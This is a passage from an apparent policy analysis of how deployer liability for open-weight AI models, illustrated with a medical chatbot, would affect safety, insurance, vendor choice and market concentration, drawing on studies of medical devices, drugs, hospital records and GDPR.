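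They also assume that the caps worked mainly through doctors, because federal law protected device makers from many state claims. This assumption looks weaker given their later work, which notes that the extent of the protection was unclear until a 2008 Supreme Court ruling. That ruling did not extend the protection to devices approved under the lighter of the two federal procedures. In most of the states concerned, the caps applied to injury claims in general, so they may also have directly reduced the pressure on manufacturers.

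Galasso and Luo describe a study of heart attack patients by Avraham and Schanzenbach that gives more direct evidence on treatment. After states introduced caps, the chance that a patient received a major intervention fell by 1.25 to 2 percentage points. Angioplasty, in which doctors widen an artery with a balloon, became less common, while bypass surgery, which is more invasive, became slightly more common. Liability therefore affected which treatment doctors chose as well as how often they intervened.

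### Lawsuits against the makers of products

Doctors are a good comparison for a clinic that uses a chatbot. The firm that builds the chatbot and sells it to clinics is also a deployer, but it is more like a device manufacturer. In their 2026 journal article *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo examined what manufacturers do after patients have sued them.

The study followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020 and counted their applications to the US regulator to sell new products. It focused on mass lawsuits, in which federal courts combine many patients' claims over the same device. Sixteen of the firms faced such lawsuits, which involved only 28 of 2,089 product categories but averaged more than 900 new cases a year while they lasted.

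During a lawsuit, a firm was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new product in the category concerned. Its chance of applying in a normal year had been 37%, which implies a fall to about 22%. Other firms in the same category also applied less often, though the fall was half as large. The effect did not spread to other categories. Applications recovered from about the second year after the case ended, but cases lasted seven years on average.

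The firms patented at least as much as before in the affected fields, and a larger share of their patents mentioned safety or technical failures, but they seem to have delayed selling the resulting products. One likely reason is that a patient's lawyer may present a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective, although states differ on whether courts will admit such evidence.

This could be a serious problem for AI. If a patient sued over the advice to rest until Monday, lawyers might tell the chatbot firm not to replace the model until the case was over, and other patients would go on using the faulty version. But changing a model is much quicker and cheaper than redesigning a pacemaker, and a firm could make the change as part of a routine update.

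Devices that firms introduced during litigation appeared safer than earlier ones, and those introduced afterwards safer still. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with these newer devices. Galasso and Luo could not calculate the rate of injury because they had no data on how many patients used each device. Doctors may also have avoided using the newer devices on their sickest patients.

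Lawsuits depended on what the public could find out. Between 1999 and 2019 the regulator received 5.8 million reports of device problems through a separate system and did not publish them. Galasso and Luo found that firms with more public reports were more likely to face a lawsuit, but additional unpublished reports made no difference to that likelihood. Few AI incidents reach a public database, and a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines may be the only party with a record of what went wrong. Deployer liability would give such a firm little reason to buy a safer model if patients never learned enough to sue.

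Liability can also change what firms do before anyone sues. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large US manufacturers in the 1980s by the cost of their liability insurance. When liability costs were low to moderate, firms with higher costs innovated more. At the sample average, liability raised spending on product research by an estimated 15% relative to the size of the business. At very high cost levels, the effect turned negative.

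This matches the idea that firms invest in safety until legal costs make the product not worth selling. But the study compared different firms over a short period, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a study of a change in the law. Some industries may simply have both more research and more dangerous products. The study's turning point also can't be applied to AI, because a legal cost that a large manufacturer would hardly notice could make a small chatbot firm withdraw its product.

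### When liability moves from doctors to drug companies

A legislature could also shift liability from the deployer to the developer. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar shift in the market for prescription drugs and found that making drug companies more liable could lead doctors to prescribe more.

The explanation depends on how lawyers handle these cases. A patient harmed by a drug can sue the company for failing to warn of the danger and the doctor for prescribing it. To win punitive damages from the company, which can be very large, the patient's lawyer often needs the doctor to testify that the warning was inadequate. In return, the lawyer may drop the claim against the doctor or settle it for a small sum. The doctor therefore faces less risk when the patient can win more from the company.

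Payments by doctors fit this account. Some states cap punitive damages, which makes drug companies less attractive to sue. Helland and colleagues found that doctors in those states paid 13–14% more in malpractice cases over medication errors. The caps had no such effect in cases that did not involve medication.

They then looked at private health insurance records of prescriptions from 1997 to 2007. Where doctors had no cap on their own non-economic damages, and so shared liability with the companies, states that exposed drug companies to more liability had 7.4% more prescriptions per visit. Where a cap protected doctors, the states with more company liability had 5.2% fewer. These are simple averages, but Helland and colleagues report a similar pattern after controlling for differences between drugs, states and years. Only a few states changed their rules, so a coincidence in one or two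 of them could have influenced the result.

This is partly because drug companies sell nationally. If every state increased these companies' liability, the companies would raise prices to cover it, which would give doctors and insurers a reason to use less of a dangerous drug. When one state acts alone, the national price barely moves, so doctors in that state get the protection without facing a higher price.

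A developer that releases its weights for free can't raise their price to cover liability, even if the whole country adopts the same rule. If it became liable and kept publishing the model, deployers could share the damages with it, and no higher price would discourage careless use. They might then use the model more widely and check it less. Deployer liability avoids this problem because the firm that decides how to use the model also pays for the consequences.

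The drug study does not show that the extra prescriptions harmed patients, and some may have gone to people whose doctors had been too cautious. Similarly, a fall in the use of open-weight models could remove helpful uses as well as dangerous ones.

### Hospitals and electronic records

Unlike drugs and devices, software can record what its users do. Before 2008, few American hospitals had replaced paper with electronic medical records. Electronic records can prevent errors such as wrong doses and prove that staff followed the rules, but they can also help a patient's lawyer. In one case, a patient who had become quadriplegic after an operation first sued over the surgeon's competence. The electronic record then cast doubt on whether the anaesthetist had been present throughout, and the case shifted to the anaesthetist.

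*Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (Miller and Tucker, 2014) examines whether this risk discouraged hospitals from adopting electronic records. Starting in the 1990s, some states adopted rules that made it easier for lawyers to demand electronic documents before a trial. Disputes in the financial industry had prompted many of these rules, so hospitals' plans probably did not cause them. Miller and Tucker compared how quickly hospitals adopted electronic records before and after the rules changed, using data on about 3,700 hospitals from 1994 to 2007.

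In an average year, 3.3% of the hospitals without electronic records signed a contract for them. The new rules cut this rate by 1.1 percentage points, or one-third. The effect was larger in states with more malpractice cases that electronic records could support, and largest among small hospitals. The rules had no significant association with the adoption of a technology that left no comparable record, which suggests that hospitals were reacting to the evidence that electronic records create rather than cutting their technology budgets in general.

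These results complicate the encouraging findings on medical devices. The threat of litigation made hospitals slower to adopt electronic records, even though the records could make patients safer. A safer device makes injuries less likely without making them easier to prove. Electronic records could also make injuries easier to prove, and many hospitals apparently gave that risk more weight than the safety benefit. Caps on damages had no significant effect on adoption in the Miller and Tucker study, so hospitals may have cared less about the size of possible awards than about how easily a patient could show they were at fault.

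An AI chatbot can store every question and answer, while a nurse who gives the same bad advice about chest pain over the telephone may leave only a short note. Deployer liability could therefore push clinics back to telephone advice, even if it is no safer, because it is harder to challenge in court. Firms that run open-weight models on their own machines could instead keep using the model and store fewer conversations, though the EU's rule on withheld evidence somewhat discourages this.

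Miller and Tucker suggest that clearer procedures for using electronic records in court would help hospitals judge their liability risk. This could limit the fall in adoption without removing liability. They also stress that access to these records may help courts identify negligent care, so a fall in adoption does not by itself make the rules that allow this access a mistake.

Privacy law can also reduce adoption. The University of Virginia describes another study by the same two economists, in which adoption of electronic records was 24% lower in states with privacy rules stricter than the federal standard. Open-weight models may have an advantage here because a hospital using them can keep the data on its own machines.

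### What managers and jurors say about AI

Most of the evidence on AI itself is about what people say they would do. In a survey experiment published in 2022, Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues randomly showed more than a thousand American managers information about different ways of regulating AI. Managers who read it considered safety, privacy and bias more important, but said they would adopt less AI. They planned to spend more on developing AI strategy and less on buying software and training staff.

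These answers suggest that the same managers could become more careful with AI and less willing to use it. But nobody in the experiment had to give up a product or pay for a safer one, and reading about a rule for a few minutes is very different from facing a lawsuit. The experiment was also about regulation in general, so it cannot isolate the effect of having to pay damages.

Other experiments have asked ordinary people to act as jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found in 2021 that people judged a doctor more favourably for accepting an AI system's advice to give standard treatment than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not protect the doctor in the same way. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed something if an AI system had detected it than if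 the AI had missed it too.

Doctors who expect such verdicts might adopt AI defensively, as they did with some medical devices. They might also avoid it, because a system that disagrees with them creates evidence against them. The experiments measure how jurors might react, not which choice doctors would make.

Miller and Tucker's results are more convincing on this point than managers' stated intentions, because a hospital that signs a contract for electronic records commits to spending money. No comparable study has measured how a change in deployer liability affects the use of open-weight models. Stated intentions could overstate the effect, since a firm may complain about legal risk and still adopt a product that saves it money. They could also understate it if the managers surveyed have not yet heard from their lawyers or insurers.

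### When deployer liability would favour safer open models

Suppose a chatbot built on a basic open-weight model earns a firm $100,000 a year and causes $60,000 of harm. A carefully tested version would reduce the harm to $10,000 but cost the firm $30,000 a year more. The table shows the firm's yearly profit in four invented situations.

| Situation | Basic model | Tested version | Firm's choice |
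|---|---|---|---|
| The firm is not liable | $100,000 | $70,000 | Basic model |
| The firm is liable for all harm | $40,000 | $60,000 | Tested version |
| The firm is liable, but half of the versions sold as tested are no safer | $40,000 | $35,000 | Basic model |
| The firm is liable, and the chatbot earns only $35,000 | −$25,000 | −$5,000 | Withdraw the chatbot |

In the second situation, liability works as its supporters hope, because the firm keeps serving patients and prevents harm worth more than the cost of testing. In the third, the firm would pay for a safer product if it could tell which products were safer. Since it can't, it keeps the basic model and accepts the damages as a business expense. In the fourth, the product earns too little to cover even the cheaper of the two options.

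Deployers therefore need a reliable way to compare models before anyone is injured. A doctor choosing a medical device can usually rely on a regulator's review and some clinical evidence, but a firm choosing between modified versions of an open-weight model may have only the uploader's short description. Independent tests for particular uses, such as how often a model directs patients with chest pain to hospital, would make liability more likely to steer firms towards safer versions. The certification schemes that Ball proposes for developers might help deployers for the same reason.

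Someone also has to supply the safer version. In Galasso and Luo's model, inventors respond to doctors' fear of lawsuits because they can charge more for a device that reduces the risk. Developers who release weights for free can't charge more for safety, but hosts and modifiers can, for instance by selling access to a tested version with fixed settings and good records. The firm in the example would pay up to $50,000 a year for such a version, the amount it would save in damages. If nobody offers one, the firm's other options are to withdraw the product or move to a closed model.

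The safer version must also reduce what the firm expects to pay. Under strict liability it does so by preventing injuries, but under negligence the firm has to predict which choice of model a court will consider reasonable. If judges treated any use of an open-weight model for medical advice as careless, a safer version would offer little legal protection, and firms would have more reason to abandon open-weight models than to improve them.

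To see which effect is stronger, researchers would need to know which version of a model each firm uses, what it uses the model for, and what it used before, none of which can be learned from download counts. Hosts could supply some of this data because they can see how much traffic goes to each version, but researchers would have to survey deployers that run models on their own machines. They would also need to count the firms that stopped using AI. Otherwise, a rise in the share of firms using tested models could simply mean that firms using untested ones had stopped using AI.

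The EU's new product liability law lets member states remove the defence for undiscoverable defects. If some remove it for software and others keep it, researchers could compare how chatbot firms' choices change in each group. If liability steers demand to safer products, the number of medical chatbots should stay fairly steady while more of them run on tested versions. If it mainly discourages use, tested versions should lose customers too. In both cases, the change should be larger for chatbots that do triage than for those that book appointments.

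## Does deployer liability favour large firms and closed models?

A chatbot firm that fears lawsuits could switch to a closed model instead of looking for a safer open-weight one, or it could leave the market to larger companies. Liability might push it in these directions for four reasons. A closed vendor may promise to share the damages, though the standard terms of leading closed vendors offer to cover copyright claims but leave injuries to the customer. Testing and record-keeping cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, and insurers may refuse cover or charge too much. Finally, a firm with compliance staff can more easily show that it was careful.

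### What vendors promise to cover

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* commit it to defend paying customers against claims that their use of its models, or the resulting output, infringes intellectual property, and to pay any judgment. This does not cover claims arising from the customer's own changes to the output or from combining it with technology that Anthropic did not provide. OpenAI's service terms, updated in November 2026, include similar exceptions and another for customers who ignored or disabled its safety features. A chatbot product always combines a model with other software, so even copyright claims may not be fully covered.

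Neither set of terms includes an indemnity for injuries. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for judging whether the output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. It does not warrant that the output is accurate, and it limits most of its other liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Under that cap, a firm that paid $300,000 a year could recover at most $300,000, however many patients were hurt. The terms also exclude indirect losses, which might include the damages the firm owed those patients.

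OpenAI states that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, much as DuPont told implant makers that its materials were not for medical use. OpenAI also holds users responsible for the actions of its agents. Such terms seem to be common. A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, described in Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), found that vendors typically cap their liability at one year's fees and do not guarantee performance.

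A firm that runs open weights on its own machines may have no contractual protection. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, warns that such firms may lack indemnities for copyright claims and for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory output. Google's terms for its medical models even require the user to indemnify Google. The risk of copyright claims is therefore a good reason to choose a closed model, but the risk of injury claims is a much weaker one, because a closed vendor's standard terms would still leave the firm to pay most of those claims.

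Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, which would favour large firms more than closed models. Vendors could also start to offer injury cover as a selling point. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu, argues that as AI makes most work cheap to produce, profits will shift to firms that can check the results and insure customers against failure. A closed vendor that sees its customers' traffic would have an advantage in that business, although a host or an insurer could also compete.

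### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Many firms already have insurance that might pay for an injury caused by AI, because their policies do not mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some people in the industry told reporters that warnings about silent cover are overblown and help to sell new products.

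Silent cover is becoming less dependable. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional AI exclusions for use from January 2026. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI from a general liability policy, the basic policy that most businesses hold. A narrower one removes only advertising injury. The third (ISO, *Exclusion*, 2025) removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products, the cover a chatbot firm would most need if its chatbot's advice injured a patient.

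The ISO definition includes any model that learns from data and can create content, so it treats open and closed models alike. The exclusions could also apply well beyond AI companies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a builder who uses AI only for a single cost estimate on a job. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer might refuse to pay.

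By 31 July 2026, insurers had filed 4,078 records of such exclusions with regulators in 49 states and the District of Columbia, and 2,369 were in force. Rosanes takes these figures from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. They count filings in each state separately, so one insurer can account for dozens, and insurers need not put a filed exclusion in every policy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that a Verisk executive who helped write the ISO wording did not know how many insurers were using it. A lawyer interviewed for the article expected exclusions to spread quickly, but thought some insurers might hold back for fear of losing customers.

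Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, while American insurers focus on excluding it. The same deployer liability rule could therefore push more small firms out of the market in the US than in Britain.

### Who can buy AI insurance

Firms that lose their silent cover can try to buy a specialist policy. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, list 14 products that offer AI cover. One from Armilla has had a limit of $25 million since January 2026, and AIUC offers up to $50 million to firms that pass its audit. Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public statements about these products and warn that the actual policies may cover less.

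The insurance market seems to serve large firms best. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) describes standalone policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow. Testudo, which began selling cover in January 2026, targets medium-sized and large companies. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched a policy for small businesses in March. But Rosanes reported in August that no "admitted" product (one sold under full state regulation) replaced the cover that the new exclusions removed. Small firms may therefore be able to buy some cover, but not everything the exclusions took away.

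Partial insurance cover for AI-related losses is already common. When Gallagher Re surveyed people who work in insurance, 20% of them knew of a client with a loss or claim involving AI in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

Insurance could also affect the choice between open and closed models. Trout, who works for AIUC, and colleagues suggest that insurers partner with the leading model vendors to track how policyholders use AI and check their safeguards. A customer of such a vendor might get a quote quickly, while a firm running a model on its own servers would have to arrange an inspection. Leung and colleagues note that insurance for technology companies' professional errors often excludes AI built in-house or covers it inadequately. An insurer might treat a retrained open-weight model as built in-house.

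Open weights also have some advantages. Trout and colleagues recommend lower premiums for firms that give testers deeper access, and a firm that holds the weights can give more access than a closed vendor's customer can. The firm can also keep the exact version that gave bad advice and rerun it during an investigation, while a closed vendor may have replaced its model by then. This could matter a great deal in a dispute over whether the model or the firm's settings caused the injury.

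Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes a badly adjusted vision system that passes an entire defective production run, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. A flaw in a popular model could cause similar claims across thousands of companies. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of the underlying model. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together hold over 80% of the market for models that businesses use through an online interface.

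If insurers follow this recommendation, a closed vendor's customer could get no payment from either the vendor or the insurer when the model gives dangerous advice. Users of open weights might face the same exclusion. But insurers that want to avoid clusters of related claims would have some reason to prefer customers spread across many models, provided those models did not all derive from the same few open-weight families.

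### Costs that do not shrink with the firm

Insurers and courts want evidence of care, and producing it costs money. Insurers may ask for test results, incident records, a way to restore earlier versions, and a named person who understands the system. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* advises customers to document who is responsible for AI and to examine their suppliers before they renew a policy. If this work costs a chatbot firm $80,000 a year, it adds $8 to each conversation for a firm that handles 10,000 a year, but only 8 cents for one that handles a million.

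Trout and colleagues concede that assessing an AI system thoroughly currently takes so much manual work that many customers could not afford it, but they hope shared standards and automated tests will lower the cost. Catalini and colleagues are less optimistic about checking in general, because they expect the human time needed to verify AI's work to remain scarce even as the work becomes very cheap.

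Compliance staff may also reduce the damages a firm expects to pay. According to the Gallagher Re report, American deployers do not generally face strict liability, but they can be liable for failing to take reasonable care, making misleading statements or breaching regulations. A hospital group with a compliance department can show a court when it tested its chatbot, who reviewed the results and what it changed. A five-person firm may have been just as careful but have no records to prove it. This advantage would be smaller under the EU's new product liability law, since a manufacturer has to pay for a defect even if its records show that it took care.

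Plaintiffs prefer to sue defendants with money, which puts larger deployers at a disadvantage. A deployer's records can also help the plaintiff, and rules that made hospitals' electronic records easier to obtain discouraged hospitals, especially small ones, from keeping records electronically. Even so, fixed costs probably favour larger deployers overall.

However, fixed costs do not necessarily favour closed models. A large deployer can afford the staff to run and test open weights, and it saves more in vendor fees than a small firm would. Liability could therefore lead small firms to use closed vendors, leaving mainly large companies using open weights.

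### An illustrative comparison

In this hypothetical example, a small deployer expects to owe $200,000 a year in damages whichever model it uses. A closed model costs $300,000 a year, and its vendor agrees to cover 60% of the damages, although today's standard terms do not cover damages for injuries. An open-weight model costs $120,000 a year to run and $80,000 a year to oversee, and it comes with no indemnity.

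With the closed model, the firm pays the $300,000 fee and $80,000 in damages, or $380,000 in total. With open weights, it pays $200,000 for the model and $200,000 in damages, or $400,000. Liability therefore moves the firm to the closed model from open weights, which would have been $100,000 cheaper if it had no damages to pay.

| Situation | Closed model | Open-weight model | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
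| No liability | $300,000 | $200,000 | Open |
| Liability; vendor covers 60% | $380,000 | $400,000 | Closed |
| Liability; vendor covers nothing | $500,000 | $400,000 | Open |
| Liability; vendor covers 60% and adds the cost to its fee | $500,000 | $400,000 | Open |
| Liability; vendor covers 60%; three times the volume | $1,140,000 | $1,040,000 | Open |

At three times the volume, every cost triples except oversight, which stays at $80,000, so open weights are cheaper again. They become cheaper once volume grows by more than a third. The indemnity therefore attracts the small firm but not the large one.

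In the fourth row, the vendor charges for the risk it takes on. It expects to pay $120,000 of the damages, so it raises its fee by that amount, and the small firm returns to open weights. The vendor can keep this customer only if it charges less than $20,000 extra for the indemnity. It might do so temporarily to win business, but to do so indefinitely without losing money, it would have to bear the risk more cheaply than the deployer can or prevent much of the harm.

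A closed vendor may be able to prevent harm, for instance by noticing dangerous advice across many customers and correcting the model for all of them. If its fee reflected the full cost of the indemnity, it would have to prevent more than half of the $200,000 in harm to become the cheaper choice. The deployer would then be paying for safety. If the vendor took on the damages without reducing them, the closed model would have no lasting advantage.

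The example also assumes that firms care only about average costs. Suppose the $200,000 represents a 4% chance of a $5 million claim. A small firm that can't insure itself might pay well over $120,000 for a vendor to take on 60% of that risk, because the claim could bankrupt it. Small firms may therefore choose closed vendors more because they lack affordable insurance than because of the expected damages.

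A temporary discount could still have lasting effects. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a deployer that learns how to adapt one developer's model, then must decide whether to switch when a rival appears. This learning makes the first model cheaper to keep using. When it is strong enough, the first developer does best to charge a low fee at the start, because it can earn the money back once switching would be costly for the deployer.

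An indemnity priced below cost could work in the same way. A chatbot firm might spend two years writing instructions and tests for a closed model, then find that returning to open weights would cost more than the extra it now pays for the closed model. Xu and colleagues also find that developers find it harder to keep a deployer whose experience carries over to other models. A firm that wants to be able to switch could therefore design its tests to work with any model.

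### Evidence from data protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, made companies answerable for how they and their suppliers handled personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied how more than 27,000 leading websites changed their use of outside vendors, such as advertising and audience-measurement companies. The websites resemble AI deployers because they choose suppliers whose mistakes they could be held responsible for.

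In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of vendors for visitors in the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Most of this increase came from vendors that used personal data, and from the growing relative shares of companies owned by Google and Facebook. This is consistent with the concern that deployers who are held responsible for their suppliers will keep the largest ones.

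But the overall changes in vendor use and concentration disappeared by the end of 2018. The changes lasted only in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. Many websites may have dropped vendors as a precaution and brought them back when the fines they expected did not come. Deployer liability might likewise move deployers to large closed vendors only briefly, except in uses where patients or customers actually sue.

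The second study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit the market, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the market, it estimates that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. That estimate does not include the value of better privacy.

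App developers resemble small chatbot firms in that many earn little from each product and can't easily absorb a new fixed cost. The number of app exits should be treated with some caution, because many apps have hardly any users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular.

Like liability for damages, a privacy rule makes a company think about its suppliers and rewards good records. The GDPR also gives people a right to compensation for breaches. However, it relies heavily on regulators, who can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even if nobody has suffered a loss. A firm whose chatbot only books appointments would therefore have little to fear from deployer liability but would still have to comply with the GDPR.

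The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which is what many of these vendors sold. Some of the fall in vendor use was therefore a direct result of the new limits, whereas deployer liability would let firms keep using any model if they paid for the harm. A website can also often manage with one fewer advertising vendor, but a chatbot firm that drops its model must replace it or close. The two studies are most useful as evidence about fixed costs and the choice of suppliers, and provide little evidence on how indemnities or insurance would affect the use of open weights.

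### Hosts as a middle path

Besides using a closed vendor or running its own servers, a small firm can rent an open-weight model from a host, which spreads the cost of security, maintenance and record-keeping over many customers. Cooley notes that hosts may offer contractual protections and support that self-hosting lacks, although customers then have to check how the host handles their data.

In the example above, suppose a host charged $150,000, which is $30,000 more than self-hosting, but halved the cost of oversight to $40,000. The small firm's total cost would fall from $400,000 to $390,000. To beat the closed vendor's best offer, the host would have to cover or prevent just over $10,000 of the expected damages. This seems achievable if the host tests each version before offering it and keeps records that help the firm find faults early.

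There is less evidence that hosts will pay for injuries. In a customer contract made public in 2025, CoreWeave promised to cover third-party claims over security incidents and infringement of intellectual property or privacy rights. That is broader than the copyright promises of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not cover harm caused by a model's advice. CoreWeave mainly rents out computing power, so its contract is only a rough guide to what a company that hosts models would accept.

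A host that did not train the model may be reluctant to insure its answers. It could more reasonably accept responsibility for its own mistakes, such as compressing the model too far or running the wrong version. The chatbot firm would still be liable for flaws in the original model, but the host would have a reason to avoid some of the faults Moonshot found when other companies ran its models.

Deployer liability could also concentrate hosting among a few large cloud companies. Google Cloud arranges insurance for its customers through Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re, and Leung and colleagues report that the programme added AI cover in May 2025. Small hosts may struggle to arrange comparable cover. Deployers might then keep using open-weight models but rent them from the large cloud companies, some of which also sell closed models.

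This would be less restrictive than a move to closed models, because a firm could take the same weights to another host if prices rose or service got worse. But it could lose this freedom if its insurance covered only one host.

### How many firms use open weights?

None of the available figures shows whether liability is already moving firms to closed models. They seem to contradict each other because they measure different things.

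| Measure | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic through Vercel's AI gateway, August 2026 | 56% open-weight | Firms that deal directly with a vendor or run their own models |
| Mozilla's survey of developers, 2026 | 79% use open models, 71% closed | How much they use each, and for what |
| Enterprise market for models reached online, cited by Trout and colleagues in July 2026 | Over 80% held by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Models that firms run on their own machines |
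| Versions of Qwen published on Hugging Face, cited by Xu and colleagues | More than 150,000 by August 2026 | Whether anyone uses them, and versions that firms keep private |

The first and third measures may conflict less than they seem to, because Vercel's figure counts traffic while market shares usually reflect spending. Open-weight models tend to be cheap. If the closed models on Vercel's gateway cost ten times as much for the same traffic, the open-weight models' 56% of traffic would account for only about 11% of spending.

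The number of published versions is an even weaker guide. An earlier count found 160,000 versions of Qwen by August 2025, more than the minimum that Hugging Face reported a year later, so the total depends on what is counted. One engineer can publish dozens of versions that nobody uses, and a hospital may rely on a retrained model every day without ever publishing it.

Researchers would need to know each deployer's size as well as its choice of model to detect concentration. If liability works as in the example, small firms should move to closed models or to hosts, while large firms keep running open weights. This shift might hardly change the overall share of open-weight use, because large firms account for so much of the traffic.

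### Use that nobody reports

Firms may also respond to liability by hiding their use of AI. Open weights make this unusually easy because an employee can download a small model to a laptop without opening an account, paying an invoice or sending data to an outside company. A clinic could ban chatbots on its lawyers' advice while a receptionist kept using one to draft replies to patients.

Insurance could give firms more reason to hide their use of AI. If a builder can lose its cover over a single AI-assisted estimate, it has a reason not to mention the AI, although an insurer that discovers the omission may refuse to pay. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covers employees' unapproved use of AI, and found several exclusions that would apply to it. A firm whose staff use AI secretly may therefore be liable for the result without being insured.

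Hidden use would also distort the evidence on adoption, because surveys would count some firms as having abandoned open weights when they had only stopped admitting to using them. This hidden use could be more dangerous than before, because nobody would test the model, keep records or ask a nurse to check its answers. A rule that accepted reasonable testing as evidence of care would give firms a reason to report their use, especially if a small firm could meet the standard without a compliance department.

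## Can deployers prevent the harm and pay for it?

Deployer liability prevents injuries only if deployers can reduce the risk and have enough to lose. A small chatbot firm may meet neither condition, because it did not train its model and one serious injury could cost more than the firm is worth.

### What a deployer can control

A deployer controls the model's permissions, the human review of its answers and the monitoring of its use. But the developer's training largely determines what information the model can give about heart attacks and how often its wrong answers sound confident.

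*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) points out that some problems, such as stereotypes in a model's output, can appear in many of its uses, while others, such as medical malpractice, are specific to one field. The chest-pain case has features of both. The fault may come from the training data, but a deployer that knows about it can send every patient who mentions chest pain to a nurse. A deployer's ability to prevent harm therefore depends heavily on its knowledge of the model.

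| Fault | What the deployer can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can change records that it only needs to read | Remove the permission | Little |
| The model is known to handle chest pain badly | Send these patients to a nurse | Retrain on more such cases |
| The model is wrong about a rare drug interaction that nobody tested | Catch some of the errors through human review | Test more widely before release |
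| Someone planted harmful examples in the training data | Very little until the fault appears | Inspect the data |

Human review can catch the widest range of faults, but its cost grows with every conversation. A nurse who has reviewed hundreds of sound answers may also miss a bad one. Monitoring often reveals a fault only after it has hurt someone.

Even when deployers can correct a fault, it may be cheaper for the developer to correct it once for everybody. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this trade-off. A deployer's own safety data suits its product better, but the developer's data helps every firm that uses the model. In Tsoy's formula, *n* training examples from the developer are worth about *n*^ρ of a deployer's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is one half, 10,000 examples from the developer do as much for each deployer as 100 of its own. If every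 example costs the same, the developer can do this more cheaply than 200 deployers, who would need 20,000 examples between them. Fifty deployers would need only 5,000, so it would be cheaper for them to do it themselves.

### When the damages exceed the firm's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed how people and firms behave when they might cause more harm than they can pay for. Suppose a chatbot firm has assets of $1 million and no insurance, and its product has a 5% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. Paying nurses $100,000 a year to check its answers would cut that chance to 1%.

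| | Society as a whole | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss without the nurses | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with the nurses | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Saving | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the nurses | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The nurses would save society four times what they cost, but the firm won't hire them because it can't lose more than the $1 million it has. Hiring them would be worth the cost to the firm only if it had at least $2.5 million to lose. Liability can therefore make a firm careful even if it could pay for only a quarter of the harm, though its victims would still go without most of their compensation.

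A negligence rule helps a little. A firm that hired the nurses would owe nothing, so it would save the full $50,000, but that is still less than the $100,000 the nurses cost. Spending on care also leaves less money for a court to take. After hiring the nurses, the firm has only $900,000 left to lose, which adds just $1,000 to the expected saving under strict liability. This effect matters less when the injury is rarer.

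Limited assets can also keep a harmful product on sale. If the chatbot earns $150,000 a year, the firm expects to keep $100,000 after damages. But the product does more harm than good even with nurses, because the nurses and the remaining injuries together cost $200,000 a year. A large company can put itself in the same position by running the chatbot through a subsidiary with few assets.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage, including one on oil drilling, that found strong evidence of this problem. There is no comparable study of AI deployers.

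A firm that can pay but will probably never have to has a similarly weak incentive. If victims hold a rich deployer liable only one time in ten, the nurses again save it just $40,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this problem from insolvency in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, and the two problems call for different remedies. Multiplying the damages by ten would restore the rich firm's incentive but would not affect a firm that already stands to lose its only $1 million.

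### Making the developer pay the rest

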